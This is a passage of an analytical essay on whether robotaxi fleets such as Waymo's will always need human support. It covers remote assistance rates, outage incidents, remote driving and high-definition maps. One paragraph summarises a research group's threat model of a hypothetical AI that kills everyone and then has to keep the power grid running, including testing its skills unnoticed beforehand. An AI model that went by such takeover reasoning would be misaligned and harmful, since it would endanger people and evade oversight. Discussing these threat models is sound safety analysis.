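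Other results also show partial progress. Nvidia's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) found that adding reasoning to a driving model cut how often it left the road in simulation by 35%, and close encounters by 25%. One software change therefore prevented about a third of one type of failure, far more than if each failure had needed its own fix. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) adapted driving software from Singapore to Boston and Pittsburgh without any recordings of local drivers. The adapted versions did much better than the originals, so the software still needed to adapt to a new city, but it could do so without local drivers to copy.

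Engineers also don't have to wait for rare events to occur at their natural rate. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites earlier work which found that adding rare scenes to the training data helps more than adding scenes at random. This matters because many current models are trained mostly on routine driving and "remain brittle" in rare situations, according to *nuReasoning* (2026). Koopman expects artificially generated training data to help but not to be enough.

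The evidence is strong enough to reject the assumption that every unexpected situation needs its own fix, but it doesn't show that generalisation will eventually cover every rare situation. Measuring how often a large fleet meets a kind of problem it has never met before would settle this, but no one has published that measurement.

### The price of each further nine

Engineers often count reliability in nines, so a system that works 99.9% of the time has three. An impressive demonstration that works 90% of the time has only one. Andrej Karpathy, who led AI work on Tesla's self-driving software from 2017 to 2022, told Dwarkesh Patel in an October 2025 interview that each nine takes the same amount of work. He recalled a perfect ride in a Waymo car in about 2014. He thought Tesla had gained two or three nines in his five years there, but wasn't sure of the number.

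Karpathy argues that a product in daily use keeps running into separate pockets of bad behaviour, and engineers have to patch each one. As they remove the common failures, those that remain are rarer and more varied, so the same effort prevents fewer of them. Going from 90% to 99% reliability prevents nine failures in every hundred trips, while going from 99.9% to 99.99% prevents nine in every ten thousand and, by his account, takes just as much work.

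Experiments at Waymo suggest a less favourable rule for one ingredient, computing power. Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, trained models of increasing size on 5.6 million miles of human driving and counted how many simulated scenarios each one failed. The results fitted a curve of this form:

failures = *a* × *C*<sup>−*b*</sup> + *K*

Here *C* is the computing used in training, and *a*, *b* and *K* are constants estimated from the results. While failures are well above *K*, each further nine multiplies the computing required by the same factor. If *b* were one half, a value chosen only for illustration, each nine would take 100 times as much computing as the one before. The work per nine could stay constant, as Karpathy describes, only if computing became cheaper or methods improved quickly enough to offset this growth.

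The constant *K* matters more in this dispute because it represents failures that no amount of extra computing would remove. A large *K* would support the deep-constraint reading, at least for this type of software. But Baniodeh and colleagues counted a scenario as failed if the car made much more or much less progress than the human driver had, so some "failures" may be harmless differences in driving style. They also found a similar constant in the models' training error and suggested several causes that better engineering could address, including the limited dataset and the simplified scene descriptions given to the models.

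Taken literally, Karpathy's rule implies that full autonomy is achievable, since if every nine of reliability takes the same amount of work, any level short of perfection takes a finite amount. The rule is sometimes treated as a reason to doubt that full autonomy will ever arrive, but it is better evidence that progress will be slow.

### Someone on the spot

Even excellent driving software could not change a tyre. In Cotra and Lee's interview, Timothy B. Lee says he expects firms to keep hiring people for the last few per cent of a job, and that those people have to be in the right place. If an economy needs a resource from a mine in Chile, someone must be at that mine. He also mentions climbing telephone poles to replace cables and moving through crawl spaces to connect them. These jobs are so scattered that no group of people living in one area could do them all.

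A remote agent in Michigan can help a car in Austin and then one in Phoenix, but a roadside crew can only serve cars nearby. Suppose a firm wants someone to reach any stranded car within half an hour, and crews average 15 miles an hour through traffic. One crew can then cover a circle with a radius of 7.5 miles, or about 177 square miles. Keeping one person on duty there at all hours takes a little over four full-time employees. If better software cuts strandings in that area from twenty a day to two, the firm still needs the same staff, unless it accepts longer waits or pays someone local by the job.

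The number of people a fleet needs on the ground therefore depends partly on how much territory it covers, and doesn't fall in proportion to its failures, so the last 1% of the work can take far more than 1% of the original workforce. Lee guesses that a society run entirely by AI would need tens of millions of people to carry out the AI's physical instructions. Ajeya Cotra had suggested that a few thousand might be enough.

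Lee's argument shows only that something capable must be at the scene, and that could be a robot. People are useful there because they are versatile. The same person can change a tyre, free a jammed door and talk to a police officer, whereas a specialised machine for each job would stand idle nearly all the time. The argument therefore holds only if no robot will be versatile enough.

Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over the physical jobs that remain. She thinks they will learn these jobs much as AI systems learned to write essays, hold conversations and write code at around the same time, through training on a very broad range of examples. A robot given an unfamiliar task could consult textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

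Lee doubts that the robots' bodies will be good enough. He points to how hard it is for a robot to pick something up without crushing it, and to the cost of a machine that has to go back to the factory when a motor in its elbow wears out after a week. But he concedes that if a job needed only a thousand humanoid robots, an AI system could manage by constantly repairing or replacing ones that broke down every week. A single taxi fleet is much closer to that case than a whole civilisation. His objection to unreliable robots is therefore weaker for fleets than for the self-sufficient AI he and Cotra were discussing, provided that something can repair the robots.

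### One missing task

A fleet can't survive unless every essential task gets done, so supporters of the deep-constraint reading don't have to show that machines are bad at most of the work.

If one trip in a thousand leaves a car stuck and nobody collects it, half the fleet is stranded in about five weeks. This assumes that each car drives 190 miles a day in trips of about ten miles, including the miles it drives empty. The table gives the same estimate for more reliable cars.

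| Trips that end without a stranding | Average miles between strandings | Half the fleet has stopped after |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 10,000 | about 36 days |
| 99.99% | 100,000 | about 1 year |
| 99.999% | 1 million | about 10 years |

Each additional nine of reliability makes the abandoned fleet last ten times as long. At 99.999%, compared with 99.9% in the first row, most of the cars would wear out before they got stranded. But without charging, every car would stop within a day or two, no matter how much the driving software improved.

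The amount of labour a task takes is also a poor guide to its importance. At one stranding per 10,000 miles, a fleet of 3,000 cars making 57,000 trips a day would have about 57 strandings a day. If each stranding took an hour to clear, seven or eight people working ordinary shifts could handle them all, but the fleet could not last without those workers.

The best reply to the weakest-link argument uses the same arithmetic. A replacement for people doesn't have to be as good as they are. A rescue machine that succeeded nine times out of ten would leave one car permanently stranded per 100,000 miles, which would extend the fleet's life as much as making the cars fail a tenth as often. The weakest-link argument shows which tasks an owner should automate first, but it doesn't show that any task is impossible for machines.

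This case looks harder to answer if the chain of necessary tasks extends beyond the fleet. AI Impacts, a research group, has made this argument about a hypothetical AI system that kills everyone and then depends on a power grid with many parts that can break. Its processors would last about five to seven years, and replacing them would require skills that engineers around the world hold in their heads and pass on through apprenticeship. The system could not be confident that it had mastered those skills unless it tested them before killing everyone, and people might notice the tests. A reader objected that the argument overlooks obvious partial solutions that a system trying to survive would look for.

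A taxi company is in an easier position because it can test a charging robot openly on an ordinary weekday, with staff standing by, and can keep buying tyres and computer chips from other firms. If "the people who support a fleet" includes everyone who makes its parts, the deep-constraint reading is much more plausible, but it is then a claim about the whole economy and has little to do with driving.

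### Work that moves instead of ending

Historians and social scientists have reached a similar conclusion by studying machines called autonomous. The historian and engineer David Mindell, in *Our Robots, Ourselves* (2015), examined undersea vehicles, aircraft, military drones and spacecraft. He found that automation repeatedly changed what people did and where they did it, without removing them. The Apollo lunar module's computer could in principle have landed the craft by itself, but in all six landings the commander took partial control near the surface. Mindell regards full autonomy as a myth and thinks the best systems combine people and machines.

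Chris Tennant and Jack Stilgoe applied a related idea to cars in *The attachments of "autonomous" vehicles* (2021), based on 50 interviews with developers, researchers and others. They use "attachments" to mean everything a supposedly independent car relies on, including its hardware and software, the behaviour of other road users and the infrastructure around it. They found that some developers try to overcome these attachments with more data, some adapt the technology to one place at a time, and others would simplify the surroundings to suit the car. The last two strategies leave the car dependent on its setting, though not necessarily on human labour.

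The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave a reason for the pattern in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial control rooms and similar workplaces. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to people. Operators get an arbitrary set of difficult tasks, often with less practice than before, because the machine now does the routine work that used to build their skill. Bainbridge also argued that people are bad at watching a reliable machine for rare faults. That applies less to Waymo's agents, who answer requests and don't monitor cars between requests, but they still have to make sense of an unfamiliar scene within seconds.

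Karpathy made the same claim more bluntly in his interview, suggesting that driverless car companies have moved the driver out of sight. He admitted that he had no inside knowledge of Waymo, and Waymo's figures don't support this. Some of the driver's work has moved to other people, but most of it is no longer done by anyone. In February 2026, Waymo's remote agents worked about 4% as many hours as its cars spent driving, using the earlier estimate of the cars' average speed. Mechanics and cleaners add to the hours people work, but taxis with drivers needed them too.

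Human work can clearly become very small, so the historical claim is about whether it ever falls to zero. Most buildings did away with their lift attendants decades ago, but a modern passenger lift still has an emergency button that connects to a person, and a mechanic still visits. This remaining work fits Mindell's pattern, but it also fits the design-choice reading, because a building owner has little to gain from automating a mechanic's occasional visits.

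Bainbridge's explanation has a similar limit. If designers always automate what they can, people will be left with whatever designers have not yet managed to automate or found worth automating. That would be true whether the remaining work was shrinking towards nothing or had reached a permanent minimum, so we can't infer from the pattern alone which is happening.

The machines in these histories also had narrow abilities. An undersea vehicle could not repair itself or take over the work of the crew that launched it, so any new task it created went to a person. If general-purpose robots become as capable as Cotra expects, other machines could do some of those new tasks, and the past would be a much less reliable guide. The record is therefore a good reason to expect that the next generation of driverless fleets will still need people, but a much weaker reason to think that every later generation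 will.

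## Do vehicles need less remote advice as their software improves?

Better driving software should reduce the need for remote advice, though not for physical help such as changing a tyre, so the rate of requests for advice is a good test of the two readings. As the software improves, requests per mile should keep falling towards zero if the dependence is a design choice, but fall and then level off if it is a deep constraint, because the open road would keep producing situations that only a person can interpret.

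The two predictions give similar request rates for years. Suppose two fleets each start at 1,000 requests per million miles. In the first, the rate halves every year. In the second, 50 requests per million miles will always need a person, and only the other 950 halve every year.

| Years of improvement | Rate falling towards zero | Rate levelling off at 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 500 | 525 |
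| 2 | 250 | 288 |
| 3 | 125 | 169 |
| 5 | 31 | 80 |
| 8 | 4 | 54 |

After two years the rates in the two columns differ by only 15%, and a move into one difficult city could hide that difference. After eight years they differ by a factor of about 14. If a company reports only that its rate has fallen, readers can't tell which column it fits.

The number of agents is no better a guide. If both fleets doubled their mileage every year, the first would make the same number of requests each year, so its staff would stay the same size even though its software was improving enough to halve its requests per mile annually.

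### What the companies disclose

All seven companies that Senator Edward J. Markey questioned in 2026 refused to tell him how often their vehicles request remote advice. Markey's office, in *Remote Back Seat Operators*, treats the refusals as a reason to doubt how autonomous the vehicles are. Waymo told Markey that its request rate would show competitors how its engineering was progressing. May Mobility, a smaller taxi developer, wrote that companies count requests in different ways, so the numbers could mislead. This is a reasonable concern, since a cautious car may request confirmation when it could have carried on. But a company's rate could still be compared with its own rate a year earlier if its rules for making requests had not changed.

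Waymo came closest to answering this question when it said that requests per mile had fallen materially, but it gave no figures or dates. Its cars resolve most requests before an agent answers, which suggests that many requests are precautionary. The share they resolve depends on how early they ask as well as how capable they are, since a car that asked sooner would resolve more of its own requests.

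Only Motional gave Markey a numerical trend. In 2022, about 90% of its remote interactions involved unusual stationary obstacles. By 2026 that share was about 6%, which Motional credits to better lane changing and avoidance. These shares don't show how the total number of interactions changed. If other interactions stayed as common as before, the total fell by 89%. If the total stayed the same, other interactions became nine times as common. Either way, interactions about stationary obstacles became about 140 times rarer relative to all others. Software can therefore take over most of a large category of human advice within four years, at least at a company whose cars, according to Markey's office, usually still have a person on board.

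An actual rate of remote help is public for only one large American fleet, and it is old. Cruise, General Motors' taxi company, stopped its driverless service in October 2023. The New York Times reported the next month that Cruise's workers had assisted its cars every 2.5 to 5 miles. Kyle Vogt, then Cruise's chief executive, replied in an online forum that the cars opened requests that often, but that many requests resolved themselves. He said the cars were receiving remote help 2 to 4% of the time, and that this was already low enough that reducing it further would save little money.

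Vogt's last remark complicates the test, because the rate of remote advice might level off either when the software reaches its limit or when the company stops trying to lower the rate. Leveling off would be strong evidence for a deep constraint only if the company had a good reason to keep lowering the rate, such as a very large fleet.

Waymo's staffing figures don't show that it has improved on Cruise. In February 2026 its agents' working hours, including time spent waiting for requests, came to about 4% of its cars' driving hours. If the agents were busy half the time and each answer took 30 seconds, they would have answered about 700,000 requests a week, or one every 5.7 miles. The true number may be far lower, because Waymo has to staff for busy periods. But 70 agents for 3,000 cars is compatible with each car requesting help several times an hour.

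Figures from the second half of 2026 show how much Waymo has grown, but not how often its cars need advice. Hubbard reports that Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September, or about 357,000 a week. In February it provided just over 400,000 a week across all its cities. The ride figures don't include the number of agents on duty in September, so they can't show whether the staff grew more slowly than the rides.

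Growth also makes a company-wide average hard to interpret. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) describes cars that keep encountering situations their software isn't prepared to handle as Waymo expands to 15 cities. New cities could raise the average even if the rate fell in every older city. The most useful evidence would be the rate in a single city over several years, measured on the same streets and at the same hours.

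California's utilities commission requires driverless taxi companies to report every stop of two minutes or more in which a car cannot proceed without outside help. Waymo treats its quarterly figures as confidential. In a filing to the commission, Waymo (2026) also argues that without an expert review of each stop, nobody can be sure whether the help was necessary. That is a fair reason not to read too much into one quarter's total, but it matters less for a trend over several years.

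### Cars per operator

Some observers, lacking request rates, compare the number of vehicles per remote operator. In one such comparison, reposted by Human Progress, the newsletter The AV Market Strategist reports that Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three vehicles, because of concerns about traffic safety and taxi drivers' jobs, but have since loosened the rule. Pony.ai, a Chinese taxi company, said in early 2025 that it had reached 20 vehicles per operator and was aiming for 30 by the end of the year. The newsletter puts Waymo at 43.

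These ratios don't measure the same thing. A company that kept one operator for every three cars because the law required it might have had software good enough for one operator per thirty. Waymo's figure of 43 includes parked cars, and counting only moving cars lowers it to about 23, close to Pony.ai's. The operators' jobs may also differ, since Waymo's agents don't have to watch cars continuously. An operator who has to watch three cars continuously cannot take on thirty, however rarely the cars need help.

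The number of cars per agent can also rise without any improvement in the software. Suppose each car needs an agent's attention 2% of the time. A fleet of 50 cars then keeps one agent busy on average, but needs more on duty because two or three cars may need help at once. A common rule in queueing theory is to employ the average number needed plus about twice its square root. That gives three agents for 50 cars, or 17 cars each. A fleet of 5,000 cars keeps 100 agents busy on average and needs 120, or 42 cars each. Each agent in the larger fleet covers two and a half times as many cars with identical software, because chance surges in demand are proportionally smaller in a large fleet.

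The rule assumes that cars run into trouble independently. When something affects hundreds of cars at once, a large pool offers much less protection.

### The power cut of December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 30% of San Francisco, and many traffic signals went dark. Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. In a statement quoted by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, Waymo said its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car sometimes requests an agent's confirmation before it crosses, and it waits until someone answers.

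This worked for the first few hours. According to Waymo's filing, some signals were out by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble with them. At about 3 p.m. Waymo began recalling some cars because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 p.m. the number of confirmation requests rose far above normal, and agents took longer to answer. Cars waiting for an answer stood still at junctions, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

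Such a backlog grows quickly once requests arrive faster than agents can answer them. Suppose a pool of agents can handle 1,000 requests an hour and receives 1,200. After one hour, 200 cars are waiting, and the next car to send a request will wait 12 minutes. After two hours, the wait will be 24 minutes. Stopped cars also block other vehicles, which can lead to more requests.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, wrote that over 1,500 Waymo robotaxis had stalled, but that figure appears to count stops, since it is nearly twice the number of cars. Waymo says ordinary congestion caused some of the stops. More than 96% of all the stops ended with the car driving on by itself, including cases where it set off after an agent had answered its request for advice.

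People had to retrieve the remaining cars by hand, at least 63 times according to SFCTA. That is about one retrieval for every 13 cars in the area, in less than half a day, although some of the retrieved cars had parked out of the way of traffic. At least three Waymo cars hindered emergency services. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. San Francisco's own filing to the commission described long waits for emergency dispatchers trying to reach Waymo. At a hearing in March 2026, Waymo acknowledged that the surge in requests had also slowed its hotline for first responders.

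Most of this favours the design-choice reading. The cars crossed dark junctions thousands of times, but Waymo had set them to request confirmation in some cases and to wait for it. Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that he saw an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. The human check was meant to make the cars safer, but it became the bottleneck. The cars might have kept moving if they had not had to wait for an answer, though perhaps at a higher risk of crashes.

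Waymo's remedies also relied on known methods. It announced a fleet-wide update to help cars cross dark junctions "more decisively", as Smart Cities Dive reported. It set up an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dead signals. It also built a way to mark a whole region as blacked out, which gives every car there the context it needs and reduces the number of separate requests for confirmation.

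However, the same evening can also support the view that dependence on human support is a deep constraint. A human driver who had passed three dark signals would realise that the whole neighbourhood had lost power, but many of Waymo's cars still sought confirmation one junction at a time. Stanford CIS noticed a related problem in pictures of robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. To clear such a jam, someone has to move particular cars first, which is difficult for a system that treats each car as independent. Waymo also relies on people in crises, with a team of incident managers on duty around the clock and more than 100 specialists on call. The update may remove most requests about dark signals, but people still have to deal with the next large disruption that nobody has prepared the cars for.

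### The jams of July 2026

The next incident came within seven months and had a different cause. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) describes dozens of Waymo cars stuck in traffic in and around the Presidio, a large park beside the Golden Gate Bridge, after a fireworks display. One passenger saw a long row of cars that were all Waymos. Some of the Waymos ran out of power, and crews had to tow them.

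Waymo blamed extreme congestion, which was certainly part of the explanation. Barmann (2026) reports in *Uber Is Blaming Waymo For July 4th Traffic Fiasco In SF* that more people came than the city expected, many in their own cars. He also describes a letter in which Uber attributed several key obstructions to Waymo. Uber had an interest in blaming Waymo because the two compete for passengers in San Francisco.

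Many people in the area lost mobile phone service that night. Koopman told ABC7 that a driverless car without communications can't get help and stays stuck. He also said that a few dozen remote assistants could not free 100 cars at once, even with a working connection. This was an outside expert's inference, and Waymo has not confirmed that its cars lost their connection or that its agents fell behind.

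The evening is weaker evidence about remote advice than the power cut was, because human drivers were stuck for hours too and no adviser could have cleared the road. A car with a flat battery needs a tow truck or a charger, however good its software is. *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (Pho, 2026) describes stalls, flat batteries and tows as a recurring pattern in the city.

Still, the two events together give the deep-constraint reading some support. December's update for dark traffic signals was of little use in July, when cars were caught in a crowd. We would expect this pattern across a city if rare events kept taking new forms. But Waymo knew when Independence Day would fall, and could have kept most of its cars out of the area or made sure they arrived with full batteries. Neither precaution needs better driving software.

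### When the connection fails

A remote adviser is useful only while the connection works, so companies have to decide what a vehicle does when it fails. Waymo told Markey that its cars can keep driving until they find an appropriate place to pull over. Motional and Nuro, another developer of driving software, described similar automatic stops. If one of Waymo's four operations centres fails, its system passes the work to the others, but this doesn't help a car when the phone network around it goes down.

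Seeking a minimal risk condition protects other people on the road, but it doesn't finish the trip. By Cotra's measure of adequacy, a fleet that has parked itself safely produces nothing. Interiano wrote that Aurora's trucks are designed to operate safely without remote specialists, which can be true even if the trucks need specialists to make some of their deliveries.

Stopping isn't always safe for others either. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) collects public reports of stops that caused harm or obstruction. In 2023 about ten robotaxis stopped at the same time in San Francisco's North Beach and blocked its narrow streets. In 2024 several cars in Austin pulled over because of severe weather and partly blocked traffic, including at a ramp. Tandon and colleagues conclude that cars need to understand gestures and spoken instructions from police officers and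 road workers, not just stop when they are unsure. Their examples come from news reports and public hearings, so they show what can go wrong but not how often it does.

The most difficult case is when a person guides a vehicle through a place where its software isn't approved to drive. Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026), in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, describe a vehicle that reaches a construction site outside its operating domain and calls a remote operator, who guides it through. If the connection fails halfway, the vehicle is left without help in a place its software was never designed for. It might hit a worker, or brake so hard that someone drives into the back of it. In earlier simulations, some of the same researchers found that braking in a straight line on a city street could be unsafe because of the traffic behind.

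Brettin and colleagues propose that companies use remote operation only where the vehicle can bring itself to a safe stop without help. To do so, the vehicle must perceive its surroundings and choose a path that minimises risk. Under this rule, remote staff can help a fleet work in more places, but only where the vehicle can still stop safely by itself. The vehicle can therefore already do part of the driving anywhere a person may guide it.

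Zoox, Amazon's taxi company, ties the size of its fleet more directly to its staffing. It told Markey that it monitors how busy its remote workers are and, if necessary, calls in more of them or reduces the number of cars available. If Waymo had done the same at 5 p.m. on the day of the power cut, fewer cars might have been waiting at junctions. The policy avoids a backlog by letting the number of people at work limit how many cars can run on a bad day.

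### Wrong advice and remote driving

Every company assured Markey that its software would reject dangerous advice. His office doubts this because of the Austin school bus case, in which a Waymo car acted on an agent's wrong answer about whether the bus's signals were active.

Markey's office asks whether the agent had an American driving licence and whether a slow connection had made the pictures out of date. Neither a missing licence nor a delay seems a likely explanation. The agent was in Michigan rather than the Philippines, where Waymo accepts local licences. Waymo's median delay from its American centres is about 150 milliseconds, which is too short to matter much for a stationary bus.

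A more plausible explanation is the type of question. If an agent suggests a path and the sensors detect a cyclist there, the software can reject the path on that evidence. If the car has asked a question of fact because its software could not determine the answer, the software has much less basis for rejecting the reply. The safeguard therefore works best against advice that would cause a collision and worst against misinterpretations of the scene, even though interpreting scenes is the main job of remote staff.

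The case weakens both readings slightly. The car needed help with an everyday sight, which counts against the view that the software is nearly ready to do without advice. But the advice was wrong, so it is harder to argue that only a person can give it. A machine that took over the job would only have to do as well as someone who looks at a few camera pictures for several seconds and sometimes makes mistakes.

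Tesla's operators do more than give advice. They can drive a car slowly as a last resort. They can also move it a short distance forwards or backwards, restart its systems and change its destination. By moving stranded cars remotely, they do some of the work that other companies do at the roadside.

Tesla's limit of 10 miles an hour for remote driving makes sense given the signal delay. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous. In that time a car travels 1.3 metres at 10 miles an hour and 4 metres at 30. Motional reported an average delay of 300 milliseconds from its vehicles to its staff, which is tolerable for giving advice but would be a serious handicap for steering. Tesla gave no figures for its own delay.

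Companies divide work between software and people differently. Tesla's operators can drive its cars remotely, while Waymo had never used its nearest equivalent outside training. If one company's cars can operate without a kind of help that another company provides, that help is probably not a deep requirement of driving in the open world. But Tesla hasn't disclosed how often its operators take control, and Waymo sends roadside crews to some of the cars that Tesla might move remotely.

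### Could an AI model give the advice?

A company could also have an AI model answer the cars' requests instead of a person. Much of the work looks suitable for one. Waymo's agents check whether a car is empty or clean, confirm what the cameras show and, in harder cases, suggest a path. A model in a data centre could use far more computing power than a car can carry. The company could also run a thousand copies of it during a power cut and very few on a quiet morning, which might prevent a backlog like the one in San Francisco.

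J3016 defines remote assistance as help from a "remotely located human", so advice from a model would not count. A company could therefore report that its remote assistance had fallen to zero while its cars requested outside help as often as before. That would still be a real reduction in the fleet's dependence on people, provided that no one had to answer the questions the model could not.

Such a model would still need a connection unless it ran in the car, in which case it would be part of the driving software. Waymo has been moving in this direction. In December 2025 it described a component of its software, trained using Google's Gemini model, that helps its cars interpret rare and complex scenes.

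None of the seven companies told Markey that an AI model was giving remote advice. In the closest test, by Wagner and colleagues, general-purpose models planned paths through unusual scenes too poorly for unsupervised driving. Advising is easier, since an adviser can tell the car which lane the cones close and leave the exact path to the driving software. Most of the models that explained their reasoning also produced plans that were better than their paths. This suggests that models may be better advisers than drivers, although the test did not measure advice.

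A larger worry is that the adviser might repeat the car's mistakes. Suppose the driving software misreads one scene in 100, and an adviser who checks every scene overlooks one in 100 of those errors. One scene in 10,000 then goes wrong. If the adviser learned from the same data as the car and overlooks half of the errors, one scene in 200 goes wrong, 50 times as many. People make mistakes too, but probably not the same ones as the software. A company could reduce the problem by using an adviser model with a different design and training data, and it would have to measure how often the adviser and the driving software failed together.

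Companies already have what they need to test whether a model could give remote advice. Waymo logs every interaction between an agent and a car, and trains its agents on recordings of real events. Agents must pass a test for each type of request before they handle it live, and Waymo then scores them on correctness and speed. It could give a model the same tests. It could also have the model answer live requests without sending the answers to the cars, compare those answers with the agents', and check both against what happened next. If the model matched the agents on every type of request, including new ones, that would be strong evidence against a deep constraint in remote advice. If it kept failing on new types however much training it received, that would provide the currently missing evidence for one.

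A partial success would be harder to interpret. Suppose a model could handle 99% of the requests that Waymo's agents answered in February 2026, and passed the rest to people. If the 70 agents on duty were busy half the time, the remaining requests would take up about a third of one person's time on average. By the queueing rule, Waymo would need two people on duty worldwide, apart from the team that deals with collisions and the police. Replacing those two positions would save about $350,000 a year at $20 an hour, so Waymo might keep them whether or not a machine could do the work.

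## Are detailed maps a convenience or a necessity?

Remote agents help a car interpret a street once it is there. A high-definition map provides some of that interpretation in advance, and people help make and correct the map. This dependence on people would be a deep constraint if driverless cars could not operate without such maps and only people could keep them accurate.

### What the map gives the car

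The car uses the map to work out exactly where it is. Satellite positioning can be wrong by several metres, which is more than the width of a lane, and it works badly in tunnels and between tall buildings. The car therefore matches the kerbs, poles and walls that its lidar measures to those stored in the map, and can calculate its position from the match to within centimetres. Nikkei reported in April 2023, in an article reposted on a forum for Cybertruck owners, that ordinary navigation needs a map accurate to about 10 metres, while self-driving needs one accurate to about 20 centimetres and sometimes 1 centimetre.

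The map also covers things that the sensors may be unable to detect, such as kerbs hidden by parked lorries and lane lines hidden by snow. When several traffic signals are in view at a large junction, the map records which one governs the car's lane. In an example from Waymo (2020), another vehicle approaches a junction from the side. The map shows that this vehicle has a stop sign, so Waymo's software can react early if the vehicle is going too fast to stop.

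Some of the entries in a detailed map are traffic rules. San Francisco has "safety zones" where passengers board buses and streetcars, and a car passing a bus stopped near one may not exceed 10 miles an hour unless a sign says otherwise. A camera can detect the bus, but someone has to learn about the law and add it to the map.

### Who makes it

To map a new city, Waymo's staff drive cars with sensors down every street. Software and people turn the recordings into a map with lanes, speed limits and signals, and Waymo tests the map before sending it to the fleet. People have been driving Waymo's cars in Chicago to map the streets since February 2026 (Shepherd, 2026, *Waymo cars map Chicago while AV bill stalls*). Illinois has not yet authorised driverless taxis, so Waymo would need someone at the wheel there anyway.

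Job adverts give some idea of the office work. One, for a *Staff Software Engineer / Technical Lead Manager* at Waymo, describes "a combination of automatic and manual techniques". Another, for a *Technical Specialist, Mapping Operations*, offers $49 to $61 an hour for work that includes coordinating vendors' teams, with a trip to India every two or three years. The duties in an advert for a map editor on hotfix.jobs include tracing roads from lidar data and aerial images, and identifying when a map fault caused a driving system to disengage.

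Surveying a new city matters less to the dispute than keeping existing maps current. If everyone who supports a fleet left, the fleet would still have maps of the cities it already served. It could not expand, but it could keep working as long as something corrected the maps as the streets changed.

### Drawing the road while driving

Software can also work out the layout of a road as the car drives along it. In the usual design, one network extracts features from images taken by cameras around the car, and a second stage projects them onto a top-down grid of the ground. A third stage predicts lane lines, crossings and road edges as sequences of points. The planning software can then use these lines much as it would a stored map, while an ordinary navigation map supplies the route.

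*MapLightning* (Zheng, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) replaces the grid of 20,000 cells with 1,200 learned summaries of the scene. It reports the highest scores so far on two public collections of driving recordings, nuScenes (from Boston and Singapore) and Argoverse 2 (from six American cities). The score runs from 0 to 100 and falls when the software misses real lines or draws false ones. A predicted line counts as correct if its average distance from the real one is within a set limit, and the score averages the results for limits of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres.

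The original version of each test is flawed because many of the test streets also appear in the training data. The overlap is 79% for nuScenes and 45% for Argoverse 2. *D2HDMap* (2026) also notes that this can inflate scores, since a network may have memorised the streets. Zheng and colleagues therefore also tested their system on streets that were almost entirely new to it, and did the same with retrained versions of earlier systems such as MapTR and MapTracker.

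| System | nuScenes, original test | nuScenes, new streets | Argoverse 2, original test | Argoverse 2, new streets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MapTR (2022) | 50.3 | 19.0 | 56.5 | 48.0 |
| MapTracker (2024) | 76.1 | 27.5 | 76.9 | 52.7 |
| MapLightning (2026) | 77.7 | 35.3 | 78.0 | 63.3 |

A network that has trained on a street stores a rough map of it in its weights. The drop in score from the original test to new streets therefore partly measures how much prior knowledge of a street helps, and a stored map also provides that knowledge. On nuScenes, the score falls by more than half. But software is getting better at unfamiliar streets. From MapTracker to MapLightning, scores rose by less than 2 points on the original tests and by about 8 and 11 points on new streets.

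Even a system with a perfect score on these tests would not replace a high-definition map. The tests cover only lane dividers, pedestrian crossings and road edges, and leave out signals, speed limits and turning rules. Even the strictest limit accepts an error of half a metre, many times what a good stored map allows. The main tests also reach only about 30 metres ahead, which a car travelling at 30 miles an hour covers in a little over two seconds.

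However, these are academic systems trained on very little data. nuScenes contains 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each, less than six hours of driving in total, and MapLightning uses cameras without lidar. A company with millions of miles of recordings can probably do much better, so the low scores on new streets are weak evidence that known methods can't drive without a detailed map.

### Why Chinese carmakers gave up detailed maps

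Chinese carmakers have tested commercially whether detailed maps are necessary, with driver-assistance systems that steer, brake and follow a route through a city while the driver stays responsible. In 2021 Huawei, which supplies such systems, planned to map more than 20 major cities by 2023 (Global Times, 2021). In April 2023 its executive Yu Chengdong said Huawei had been collecting data in Shanghai for one or two years and still hadn't covered all 9,000 kilometres of the city's roads. He called the maps "very expensive".

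The cost of surveying can't be the whole explanation. The Nikkei article cites an industry white paper that put the cost at 10 yuan ($1.44) per kilometre for a map accurate to 10 centimetres, and up to 1,000 yuan ($144) for one accurate to 1 centimetre. Even at the higher rate, surveying all of Shanghai once would cost about $1.3 million, which Huawei could easily afford.

But carmakers sell to people all over the country. China has more than 5 million kilometres of road, so surveying it all once at the higher rate would cost over $700 million, not including processing the data or updating the map. Zhu (2023), in *Urban navigation, can you do it without a map?*, reported that most suppliers updated their maps quarterly, far too rarely for city driving. Only six large cities had pilot schemes that allowed such maps for connected cars.

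Licensing made this worse. 42HOW's *Is pure vision the optimal solution for autonomous driving, abandoning high-precision maps?* (2022) counted just over 20 companies with the top-grade licence needed to produce electronic navigation maps. Their map formats differed, so a carmaker would find it hard to switch suppliers. According to a market summary from GII, stricter reviews discouraged carmakers from seeking the licence themselves, and some turned to mapping in real time.

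Licensing can't be the whole explanation either, because Huawei already held the top-grade licence in 2021. Carmakers that give up detailed maps are also still subject to the licensing rules. The responsible ministry, quoted in CTILS's *Navigating China's Digital Map Regulations*, counts collecting or even storing a car's images and measurements of the road as surveying. Carmakers must either hold a licence or hire a firm that does, as CarSifu's *China says automakers must have licences for mapping data in smart cars* reported. The best explanation is that detailed maps covered too little of the country and went out of date too quickly, and cost and licensing made both problems harder to fix.

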